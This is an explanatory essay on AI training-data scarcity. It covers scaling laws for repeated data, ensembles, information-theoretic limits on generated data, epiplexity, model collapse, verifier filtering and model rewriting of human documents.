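In his July 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*, OpenAI researcher Will Depue expects AI companies to spend money on that scale anyway. He estimates that they now spend about $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers and predicts over $100 billion by 2030. The money would pay for licences to private archives, book scanning (which Anthropic has already done) and work by experts.

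Paying experts to write could not add much to the quantity of text. If an expert costs $100 an hour and writes 1,000 words in that time, $100 billion buys a trillion words, or about 1% of the distinct good text on the web. Depue is more interested in coverage. Public documents leave out much of what people know about their jobs, such as how an insurer handles an unusual claim or which steps an engineer skips when a machine is old. He argues that current models would be as good at accounting, law and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for those areas.

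He may be right about the missing knowledge, but spending more on records would not give a developer a test for legal advice like the ones that exist for code. A reader who commented on the essay argued that if private data become so valuable, the companies that own them have strong reason to keep them, because selling would help an AI company copy what makes them competitive.

Depue also writes that there are only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text. That figure, from Epoch AI, already includes repetition, so there is less text than he suggests.

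Some of the text that developers collect as human writing is now written by AI. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day. That would be nearly 50 trillion tokens a year, or between a tenth and a quarter of their estimate of what people were uploading. Most of those words went into private chats, so the figure doesn't show how much AI text was on the web, but it covers only one company at a time when far fewer people used AI.

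In Floridi's terms, a new crawl of the web mixes historical and hybrid data, with no labels to tell them apart. Epoch AI's estimate of uploads excludes machine-written text, but a developer who downloads a billion pages can't exclude it as easily. Text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is mostly free of this problem, but nobody can produce more of it.

### Training on the same text again

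The estimate of 300 trillion tokens relies heavily on repetition, so it matters how much models learn from data they have already seen. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure this. Their largest, with 8.7 billion parameters, made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

They summarised their results in a formula for the effective size of a dataset:

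D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Training for four epochs makes a dataset worth 3.7 times its size, and training for sixteen makes it worth 10.5 times its size. More epochs can never raise the value above 16 times the original. Villalobos and colleagues used a much lower figure because getting close to this limit would take an enormous amount of computing.

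The formula fails to account for the harm that too much repetition does. As repetition increases, a model eventually overfits, meaning that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the earlier team knew this and excluded most overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, it reads

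L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1+R))^β + P × R × N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term is the penalty, in which P is a constant that depends on how the model is trained. The penalty doubles if the model is twice as large and halves if there is twice as much distinct text. A more detailed version, in which each further epoch does more damage than the last, fitted the results even better.

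The researchers then tested what the formulas recommend. They took 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and trained the model that each formula said would be best:

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

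This is strong evidence for the penalty at small scale, since a formula can fit old results well and still lead to bad choices. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) offers some independent support. Leaving out such a penalty made its fitting error 1.8 to 3.4 times as large, although the data were not enough to determine how quickly the penalty grows with each epoch.

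Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly by calculating, for each run with repeated data, how much fresh text would have given the same loss in a single epoch. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five epochs in models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in models with 300.

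At that point, training on a dataset for five epochs is as useful as having 1 + 4 × ½ = 3 times as much data, and training for ten is as useful as having 5.5 times as much. Epoch AI's factor of three to five therefore looks about right, even though it came from an older formula with a known flaw.

The useful number of epochs falls as the model grows if the amount of text stays the same. With one billion distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong found that the best number was about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters and four for one with two billion. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, saw the same pattern with medical and legal text. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, a model with 520 million parameters did much better after eight epochs than after sixteen, although sixteen had been better for a model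 a tenth of the size. A developer who tuned the number of epochs on a small model could therefore make a larger one worse.

### Better recipes

All these figures depend on how developers train, and most training methods date from a time when models saw each token only once. Weight decay, for example, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. The stronger decay made models slightly worse after a single epoch, so developers had little reason to use it while they had plenty of text.

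Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get if text was scarce and compute was unlimited. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens. Adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss under ordinary methods, but larger models kept improving when the researchers used up to 30 times the usual weight decay.

They got a bigger gain from ensembles. They trained several smaller models instead of one large one, using the same text but a different random start for each, and averaged their predictions. The average is better than any single model's prediction because each model picks up somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the ordinary recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

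Running five models takes five times as much compute as running one. An ensemble of eight models wrote new text, which is hybrid data. A single small model trained on a mixture of that text and the original kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, without the compute needed to run all eight.

In their most striking result, a combination of eight models that continued their training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% across three tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2%. The comparison slightly favors the ensemble because the larger run used settings from an earlier paper. Smaller batches alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and they might have helped the larger run too.

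Later work has stretched limited data further. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* describes a benchmark called Slowrun, which gives everyone the same 100 million tokens and sets almost no limit on compute. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens, a tenfold gain. Developers can also have a model rewrite the text between epochs. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, found that this produced 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition.

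Such gains are much less certain at the scale of the largest models. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the advantage to stay constant beyond that, but Llama 3 was trained on over 9,000 times as many. Their five-model ensemble also had 35 parameters per token. At that ratio, a developer with 15 trillion tokens would need more than 500 trillion parameters.

Training time also limits how far repetition can stretch the data. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that smaller batches reduce overfitting when text repeats. Smaller batches and other changes, such as joining documents in new combinations for each epoch, raised the useful number of epochs from 8 to 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But smaller batches require more training steps, which must run one after another, so adding chips helps only up to a point. Min extrapolates that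 training a 70-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion distinct tokens could take over 20 years.

If developers found a way to make the whole stock go five times as far, they would delay running out by less than two years, assuming demand kept growing 2.5-fold a year. A tenfold gain like the one on Slowrun would delay it by about two and a half years.

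## Whether generated data can contain anything new

Once repeating text stops helping, a developer can have a model generate more text. A model can produce trillions of tokens for far less than experts would charge, but developers trained it on text they already have. Can its output teach another model anything that the original text couldn't?

### The case against generated data

The strongest argument that it can't has four steps:

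1. A model's output depends on the world only through the model's training data.
2. No processing of data can increase the information that the data hold about the world.
3. The output therefore holds no more information about the world than the training data did.
4. So a model trained on the output can't learn anything that it couldn't have learned from the original data.

Step 2 is a theorem, the data processing inequality. Let X be the part of the world we want to know about, D the training data and Z the model's output. If X affects Z only through D, which mathematicians write as X → D → Z, then

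I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

I(X;D), the mutual information between X and D, is the average number of bits by which seeing D reduces our uncertainty about X.

Suppose it rains in a town on half of all days, and X is whether it rained last Tuesday. We start with one bit of uncertainty about X. D is a diary whose owner records the weather correctly nine times in ten. Reading it cuts our uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the diary holds 0.53 bits of information about the rain. A model then reads the diary and writes a report, which reproduces the entry correctly nine times in ten. The report is right about the weather 82% of the time (occasionally two errors cancel out), so it holds 0.32 bits. If the model wrote a thousand such reports, we could work out almost exactly what the diary said, but we would still have only 0.53 bits of information about the rain.

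Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. We can count what the diary and the report together tell us about the rain in either order:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

I(X;Z|D) is the information about the weather that the report adds for someone who has already read the diary. It must be zero, because the model had no other source. I(X;D|Z), the information the diary adds for someone who has already read the report, can't be negative. The report therefore can't contain more information about the weather than the diary does. Random sampling makes each report different but doesn't change this, because the random numbers have no connection with the weather.

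The theorem is correct, but one can deny that real models depend only on their training data, or that mutual information measures what a model gains from training.

### Letting the world in

Li and colleagues call a training loop closed if everything in it comes from the model and random numbers, and open if an outside signal also affects what the model learns. They say that some real training is open. They use "synthetic" for anything that an automated process produces for training, including scores and verdicts, so the term covers both hybrid and synthetic data in Floridi's senses.

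If S is the outside signal, the limit becomes

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

The loop is open if the last term, the information the signal adds for someone who already has the data, is greater than zero. Suppose a neighbour's rain gauge is also right nine times in ten, and its errors are unrelated to the diary's. The diary and the gauge together hold 0.74 bits of information about the rain, 0.21 more than the diary alone. If a developer had the model write reports for many days and kept only those that agreed with the gauge, about 98% of the kept reports would be right, compared with 82% before filtering. Some of the information in the improved dataset would have come from the gauge, even though the model wrote every word.

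The same formula applies to each new round of training, with the current model in place of D. The signal has to keep adding information the model doesn't yet contain.

Li and colleagues use this to explain why training on generated data has had mixed results. Models that train repeatedly on their own output without an outside signal tend to lose variety and accuracy. The clearest successes have used signals from proof checkers, compilers and software tests. Softer signals, such as a separate teacher model or a fixed list of written principles, have also worked when they stayed the same while the model changed.

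One of the team's experiments shows why the signal needs to stay fixed. The team trained a model, the judge, to decide whether a chatbot's replies meet criteria such as being concise. In one version, the judge guessed the criteria from the conversation and then trained on its own earlier verdicts. The replies never changed, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them. Its criticisms looked reasonable in any single round, so nobody inside the loop would have noticed the problem.

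An outside signal can also carry the wrong information. In another experiment, all the correct solutions came from Google's Gemini, which writes at length, and all the incorrect ones came from MiMo, a terser model. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training score kept rising, but its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving until the researchers mixed the sources.

Li and colleagues argue that a model learns more efficiently from a verdict of right or wrong than from a sample answer, because a sample answer also trains it to copy one of many acceptable wordings. This seems right for problems the model sometimes solves. If it succeeds half the time, each verdict provides one bit of information. But if it succeeds once in a million attempts, each verdict provides about 0.00002 bits, and a single worked solution would be far more useful.

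Li and colleagues describe degradation as "the predicted outcome" of a closed loop, but the inequality also allows information to stay the same, and it doesn't cover test scores. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports that small models improved in a nearly closed loop, where they practised on problems they had written themselves and people supplied only a list of broad topics. The paper adds that the method "can only amplify existing knowledge" and that errors a model makes consistently still enter its training.

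The other weakness is that mutual information doesn't distinguish between knowing something and being able to work it out eventually, which matters a great deal for a real model. Proof checkers, which are among the best examples of a useful signal, show the problem. A checker's verdict follows from the proof and the rules of logic. If those rules are already in the training data, as they are in any large crawl of the web, a reader with unlimited time could work out the verdict without the checker, so I(X;S|D) is strictly zero.

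### Where AlphaZero's knowledge came from

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, using the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training program is short, but the finished network has tens of millions of parameters and plays better than any human. They ask where all the information in the network came from.

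By classical measures, AlphaZero's training created hardly any new information. A fixed calculation can't increase Shannon's measure of information. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, can't be much greater for the network than the combined length of the rules and the training program. Both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer wouldn't need AlphaZero, since it could use a short program to follow every possible line of play to the end of the game and choose the best move, a search that no real computer could ever finish.

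Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure for observers with limited computing power, which they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Imagine sending someone a dataset in as few bits as possible. You first send a program that predicts the data, then the corrections for everything it fails to predict. A more elaborate program takes more bits but needs fewer corrections. Among all the programs that run within a time limit T, you choose the one with the smallest total:

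|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(data)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected surprise that remains, which is the same quantity as the loss added up over the whole dataset. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program. The remaining surprise is the time-bounded entropy, or how random the data look to an observer with that much time.

English text has a lot of both epiplexity and entropy. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very little of either, because a tiny program predicts them perfectly. A million coin tosses have low epiplexity but high entropy, because the best program just gives each side a probability of one half, and the corrections take a million bits.

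Computation can increase these quantities. Encryption software can stretch a 256-bit key into a million binary digits that no practical test can distinguish from coin tosses. The digits hold at most 256 bits of information by Shannon's measure, but to anyone without the key they appear to hold nearly a million. The proof of this relies on an assumption that cryptographers widely accept but haven't proved.

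However, this result is about randomness, and the digits contain almost no structure to learn. For structure, the paper proves only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, and a logarithm grows very slowly. The claim that computation can create a lot of structure rests on experiments.

These results don't refute the data processing inequality, which is a theorem about mutual information. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes an older measure, predictive V-information, as letting computation create information "in violation of" the inequality, but predictive V-information is a different quantity from mutual information.

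### Measuring structure

Nobody can search through every possible program, so researchers estimate epiplexity from a neural network's training. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose a model's loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens. The loss is on average 3 bits above its final level, so the estimate is 3 million bits. The estimate is zero for random data, because the loss never falls. It is also small for trivial data, where the loss might drop from 10 to 0 within a thousand tokens, which gives only 5,000 bits.

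This estimate is rough. A more rigorous method, which measures how far a student model lags behind a teacher during training, usually gives figures several times lower. The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order, though, and the rigorous one takes two to ten times as long.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. A model was given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the patterns are simple, and the model soon predicted them perfectly. Under rule 30, it made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, its loss kept falling slowly and it learned far more structure than under the other two rules.

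All three rules are constitutive in Floridi's sense and can generate unlimited synthetic data, but only rule 54's data had much to teach.

A model can also learn skills that the program generating its data never used. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, while the reader has to work backwards from them. In one experiment, a program wrote sequences of eight symbols, using a table of the probabilities of each symbol following another. The program had the whole table, but the model saw only part of it and learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence itself, which the program never did.

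Even reordering data can change what a model learns. One model was trained on records of chess games with the moves first and the final position last, and another on the same games with the final position first. The second model had the harder task, because the position is easy to work out from the moves but the moves are hard to work out from the position. It had a higher loss but learned more structure. After further training, the two were equally good at chess puzzles, but the second was much better at judging which side was ahead.

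Finzi and colleagues stress that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because the structure may be irrelevant to that task. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested whether raising epiplexity helps in practice, using two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One copy wrote text for the other to learn from and earned a reward when the text increased the learner's estimated epiplexity. The learner's average score on seven language tests rose from 73.9 to 76.7, although it had seen no more human text.

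This evidence is weaker than it looks. Text from a copy that received no reward raised the score to 76.0, so most of the gain didn't depend on epiplexity. Much of the gain came from one grammar test, on which the original model's scores varied widely between runs. The learner also became slightly worse at predicting real web pages.

The generated text was hybrid data, since GPT-2 had learned from web pages. The gain disappeared when both copies started with random parameters, so the text probably helped the learner make better use of what it had already learned from those pages. Mixtures in which half or three quarters of the text was human-written did best.

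Training loops that receive no outside information also seem to run out of new structure to learn. In R-Zero, one model writes mathematics questions and another answers them, and the most common of several answers counts as correct. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. To measure what was new in each round, they trained a small model on the previous round's questions and answers. They then tested how much harder the latest ones were to predict. The difference fell to zero in the third round. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in the fourth and began to decline in the ninth.

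Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, measured epiplexity while a model set itself programming problems. Epiplexity fluctuated sharply instead of rising, and the model got worse at solving problems while the problems it set became less varied. They conclude that such systems need to seek out new documents and other outside sources, though they note that few researchers have tested epiplexity.

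### Implied facts and observed facts

Every whole number is the sum of at most four squares (7, for example, is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1). This theorem follows from the basic rules of arithmetic, so Shannon's ideal observer was never uncertain about it, but everyone else needed a proof. A computer given only those rules could in principle find one, and a model trained on the proof would gain something it could use.

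No one can deduce whether it rained in a town last Tuesday from arithmetic, the laws of physics, or anything people wrote the week before. A model could generate a million weather reports for that day, half of them with rain, and match the local climate perfectly. But someone who read them all would know no more about Tuesday than before, whereas checking the rain gauge would mostly settle the question.

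Computation can therefore make implied facts usable, but it can't supply facts that neither the data nor the rules imply. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) reach a similar view from a sceptical position in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They treat the inequality as a limit on what a system can learn, but accept that different search methods can reach different parts of the available information.

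Whether something is implied depends on what has already been recorded. Given Monday's air pressure and satellite images, the equations of the atmosphere imply a good deal about Tuesday's weather, which a supercomputer can calculate. Human text must also imply many things that nobody has written down. One medical paper might report that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another that this enzyme worsens a disease. A model could combine these findings and suggest the drug as a treatment, but only a trial could show whether it works in patients.

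Simulators combine both kinds of fact. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) explains that a risk model can learn from a simulator of market crises because it doesn't have the simulator's source code and has to discover the patterns itself. The simulated crashes show what follows from the programmers' assumptions about investors, but someone still has to look at a real crash to find out whether real investors behave that way.

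## Model collapse: training repeatedly on a model's own output

A model that trains only on its own output can't learn new facts about the world, but the information argument doesn't establish how quickly it will lose old ones. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Papers on the subject call such output "synthetic", though most of it is hybrid in Floridi's terms.

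### Two worked examples

Suppose a model has learned exactly how common every surname in a country is, and one surname belongs to 1 person in 1,000. The model writes a list of 1,000 names. The chance that this surname is missing from the list is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

A second model learns only from the list. If the surname isn't on it, the second model gives the surname a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. If the surname is on the list, it faces a similar risk in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten.

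This loss doesn't show up in the surname's average share, which stays at one in 1,000 over many repetitions of the experiment because the name becomes more common in the few chains where it survives. Longer lists can still leave out rarer names. A list of 10,000 names will almost certainly include this surname, but it has a 37% chance of missing one held by 1 person in 10,000.

The second example is a bell curve. A model draws 100 heights from the curve, and the next model fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those 100 heights most probable. The new curve is slightly too narrow on average, because it measures spread around the sample's own mean, and that mean always fits the sample a little better than the true one. The expected variance shrinks by 1% each generation, so after 100 generations it is

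0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

times its original value. A typical run ends at only about 13%, since a few runs that happen to widen pull up the average.

Statisticians can correct the 1% bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that even with this correction, the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability one.

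They call the disappearance of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model's distribution has little resemblance to the original and often much less variety. They identify sampling as the main cause, but a model too simple for its data or biases in the training procedure can also contribute.

### The 2024 experiment

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" appeared in *Nature* and made model collapse widely known. In its language experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This cut the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. They then divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The next model trained on these continuations, wrote its own, and so on. The paper includes sample text from models up to the ninth generation.

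The models got worse when each generation trained without any of the original text. Given a prompt about building medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more of the sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation.

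Without original data, performance worsened but did not collapse completely. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that a chart in the preprint shows perplexity levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. If the first model's perplexity was 34, that is between 38 and 51, still far better than 115.

The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the collapse worse. Beam search keeps only the few most probable continuations at each step, so unusual wording was already scarce in the first generated dataset. The experiment also discarded all or most of the human text after the first round, and later researchers questioned whether any developer would do that.

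### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of training models repeatedly on generated data. Each model's output either replaced the previous dataset or was added to the original data and all earlier output.

The researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss rose with every round when the models' output replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. Adding output also makes the dataset larger, so they tested replacement with datasets that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

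The team also proved a result for linear regression, where a model estimates the coefficients of a linear formula from noisy data. If c is the error of the first model, the expected error of the nth model is

c × n

when data are replaced, and

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

when they accumulate. The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. The noise that enters in round i affects only one part in i of the dataset, and squaring the error turns this into 1/i².

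| Training data | Error of the 10th model | Error of the 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, same size each round | 10c | 100c |
| Latest output only, growing each round | 2.9c | 5.2c |
| Original data plus all output so far | 1.55c | 1.63c |

A model can still lose details when its average error is bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulation. The later models still varied the main features of a face but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. The TinyStories experiment would hardly reveal this kind of loss, because the stories contain little rare knowledge. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them, so even the "real" data in that experiment were hybrid.

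Accumulation also takes more compute with each generation, since the 100th model trains on 100 times as much data as the first. A developer with a fixed budget would have to train on a sample of the accumulated data. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the loss seems to stabilise in that case too, but nobody had proved it when they wrote.

### Adding fresh human data

Fresh human data can bring back what the loop has lost. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 names in each round come from real people and the model generates the other 900. If the rare surname has disappeared, it has about a 10% chance of returning in each round. In the long run, it would still be missing from about two-thirds of lists, compared with 42% if half the names were real and 37% if all of them were.

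Research has produced conflicting answers about how much human data is enough to prevent collapse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a small share of generated data did serious damage and others in which mixing human and generated data prevented collapse completely. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed shares of human data are not enough, and that the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the quality of the first model and the growth of the dataset as factors alongside the share of human data. These studies concern how much human data stops the decline over many rounds, not which mixture is best for training a single model.

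### Filtering with a verifier

Before training on a model's output, developers usually have a person, a program or another model filter out the worst of it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this filtering over many rounds in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. In their theory, a verifier has an imperfect belief about the right answer and accepts generated examples that are close enough to that belief. The model then trains on the accepted examples and generates more.

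Filtering makes the model's estimate less noisy but pulls it towards the verifier's belief. If θ_k is the model's estimate after k rounds and θ_c is the verifier's belief, then

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) × E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The truth doesn't appear in the formula at all, so the model ends up agreeing with the verifier whether or not the verifier is right. A stricter verifier gets it there sooner but doesn't change the destination.

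Suppose the average height in a population is 170 cm. A model estimates 165 cm from a few measurements, and the verifier's estimate is 172 cm. If each round of training moves the model's estimate a fifth of the remaining distance toward the verifier's, it reaches 169.7 cm after five rounds. With more rounds, it passes 170 cm and settles at 172 cm. That is still more accurate than its first estimate, but stopping after five rounds would have produced a better model. If the verifier's estimate were 180 cm, the model would end up twice as far from the true average as it began.

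The experiments of Yi and colleagues are mostly consistent with this. They trained an image model on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. The model reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real digits. Without filtering, it deteriorated badly. However, the successful verifier had itself been trained on the 60,000 real digits, so the improvement came indirectly from human data. With weaker verifiers, image quality plateaued early or even declined.

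In a test on news summaries, a verifier filtered a language model's output by comparing each summary with one written by a person. The model, which had 135 million parameters, improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, its scores fluctuated around their starting level for 15 rounds, so unfiltered retraining didn't cause a collapse in scores on this task.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, considered a verifier that measures errors exactly and accepts any answer within a set tolerance. If the verifier is strict enough and training updates all the model's parameters, the original error shrinks by a constant factor each round. But stricter checking isn't always better, because it leaves fewer examples to train on, and if the model's answers vary too little, the verifier mostly accepts cases the model already gets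 right. Moderate randomness in the answers can therefore help.

An imperfect verifier is more dangerous when its mistakes are all biased in the same direction. Li and colleagues note that random disagreements tend to cancel out during training, while a consistent bias accumulates. For example, a verifier that slightly prefers confident prose would make each generation more confident. Filtering can also reduce variety. The digit verifier disproportionately rejected digits that were hard to generate.

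### How much this matters for real models

Schaeffer and colleagues think the danger has been greatly exaggerated. They went through 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some count any rise in the average loss as collapse, while others require the loss to rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Others define collapse as a change in the distribution, in which variety shrinks, different kinds of case blur together, rare cases disappear or impossible ones appear. Another defines it as a change in the scaling law, so that extra data no longer help as much as before.

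The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not another. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's team said collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. The bell curve causes similar confusion. Its expected distance from the original grows without limit because its centre drifts, not because its tails disappear.

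Their other main objection is that the most alarming results come from replacing all the data in every round. In practice, existing web data remains available after a model is trained, and the leading companies already have copies of the web from before ChatGPT. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long a process like the surname example would take to reduce a web-sized dataset to a single outcome, and conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the effect. They expect no catastrophic rise in average loss.

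This is a convincing answer to the claim that generated text will make future models useless. It comes partly from the same researchers as the work on accumulation, but the criticism of replacement doesn't depend on who makes it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which studies networks of models, supports a similar view. It finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learns only from stable sources.

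The calculation about trillions of models is much less reassuring about rare knowledge, because it measures the time until only one outcome remains, and rare outcomes disappear first. An outcome expected to appear once in a dataset has a 37% chance of being missing from the next one, whether the dataset has 1,000 entries or 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that real models will lose some rare cases, but say that nobody knows how many or how quickly.

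The damage would barely change the average loss. If one token in a million concerns a rare disease, and the model's loss on those tokens rises from 2 to 10, the average rises by 0.000008. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes earlier work in which collapse removed the rare end of the distribution instead of weakening everything evenly, and language models stayed fluent while their facts got worse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that an average over many training chains is little use to a developer who can afford to run only one.

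Even a count of rare cases can mislead. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained a small image model on pictures of clothing and accessories, adding noise to some of the generated images between rounds. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had blurred the real bags and caused the classifier to label other items as bags.

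The surname example probably overstates the risk for language models, which do more than count examples in their training data. They can use the patterns of a language to write good sentences that never appeared in that data, but they can't use those patterns to work out an isolated fact, such as a minor poet's year of birth. Old copies of the web preserve many such facts, so the most exposed are those recorded only after 2022.

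### Evidence from recent web crawls

The most direct test comes from Hugging Face's *FineWeb* (2024), which describes how the company built a 15-trillion-token dataset from the web archive Common Crawl. The team trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of 96 crawls, using 27 billion tokens per model. Models trained on the latest crawls did well on standard tests, even though phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", had become much more common in those crawls. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds the same rise in the FineWeb dataset by estimating how likely each text is to be AI-written.

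Hugging Face concluded that AI-written text didn't seem to do drastic harm, but doubted whether this would hold for much larger training runs. The comparison can't separate the effect of AI-written text from other changes in the web, and the team found no clear explanation for why some crawls were better than others.

A later study, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), continued the training of six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on web pages newer than their original data. It reports that this training updated the models' knowledge without catastrophic forgetting. The pages came from a subset chosen for its educational value, so the result applies only to filtered web text.

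Neither experiment repeated the loop for several generations, and a model can score well on common questions even if it has lost rare knowledge. A better test would compare how well models trained on older and newer crawls recall obscure facts that both crawls should contain. Researchers could also measure the share of rare words in a model's output, as *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) does in its experiments with repeated training.

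## Hybrid text: human documents rewritten by a model

In the experiments on model collapse, models mostly wrote freely, and later models learned from that text. Developers who want more pretraining text often constrain the model more by asking it to rewrite a human document. The result is hybrid in Floridi's terms, though papers usually call it "synthetic".

### One paragraph, three versions

Suppose a web page says: "Feed a sourdough starter once a day if you keep it on the counter. In the fridge it needs feeding only once a week, but let it warm up before you bake." A rewriter could turn this into:

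| Style | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| FAQ | How often should I feed a starter that I keep in the fridge? Once a week. On the counter, feed it every day. |
| Table | Counter: feed daily. Fridge: feed weekly, warm up before baking. |
| Tutorial | 1. Choose the counter or the fridge. 2. Feed the starter daily on the counter or weekly in the fridge. 3. Let a chilled starter warm up before you bake. |

Training a model on the original four times makes the exact wording easy to memorise. The three rewrites state the same facts in different sentences. The FAQ also trains the model to give "once a week" as the answer to a question, which is how a user will probably want it.

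Rewriting can also clean up a page. In an example from Yu and Xiong, web scraping had left the name of an unrelated chemical in a sentence about plant embryos, and their rewriter removed the name.

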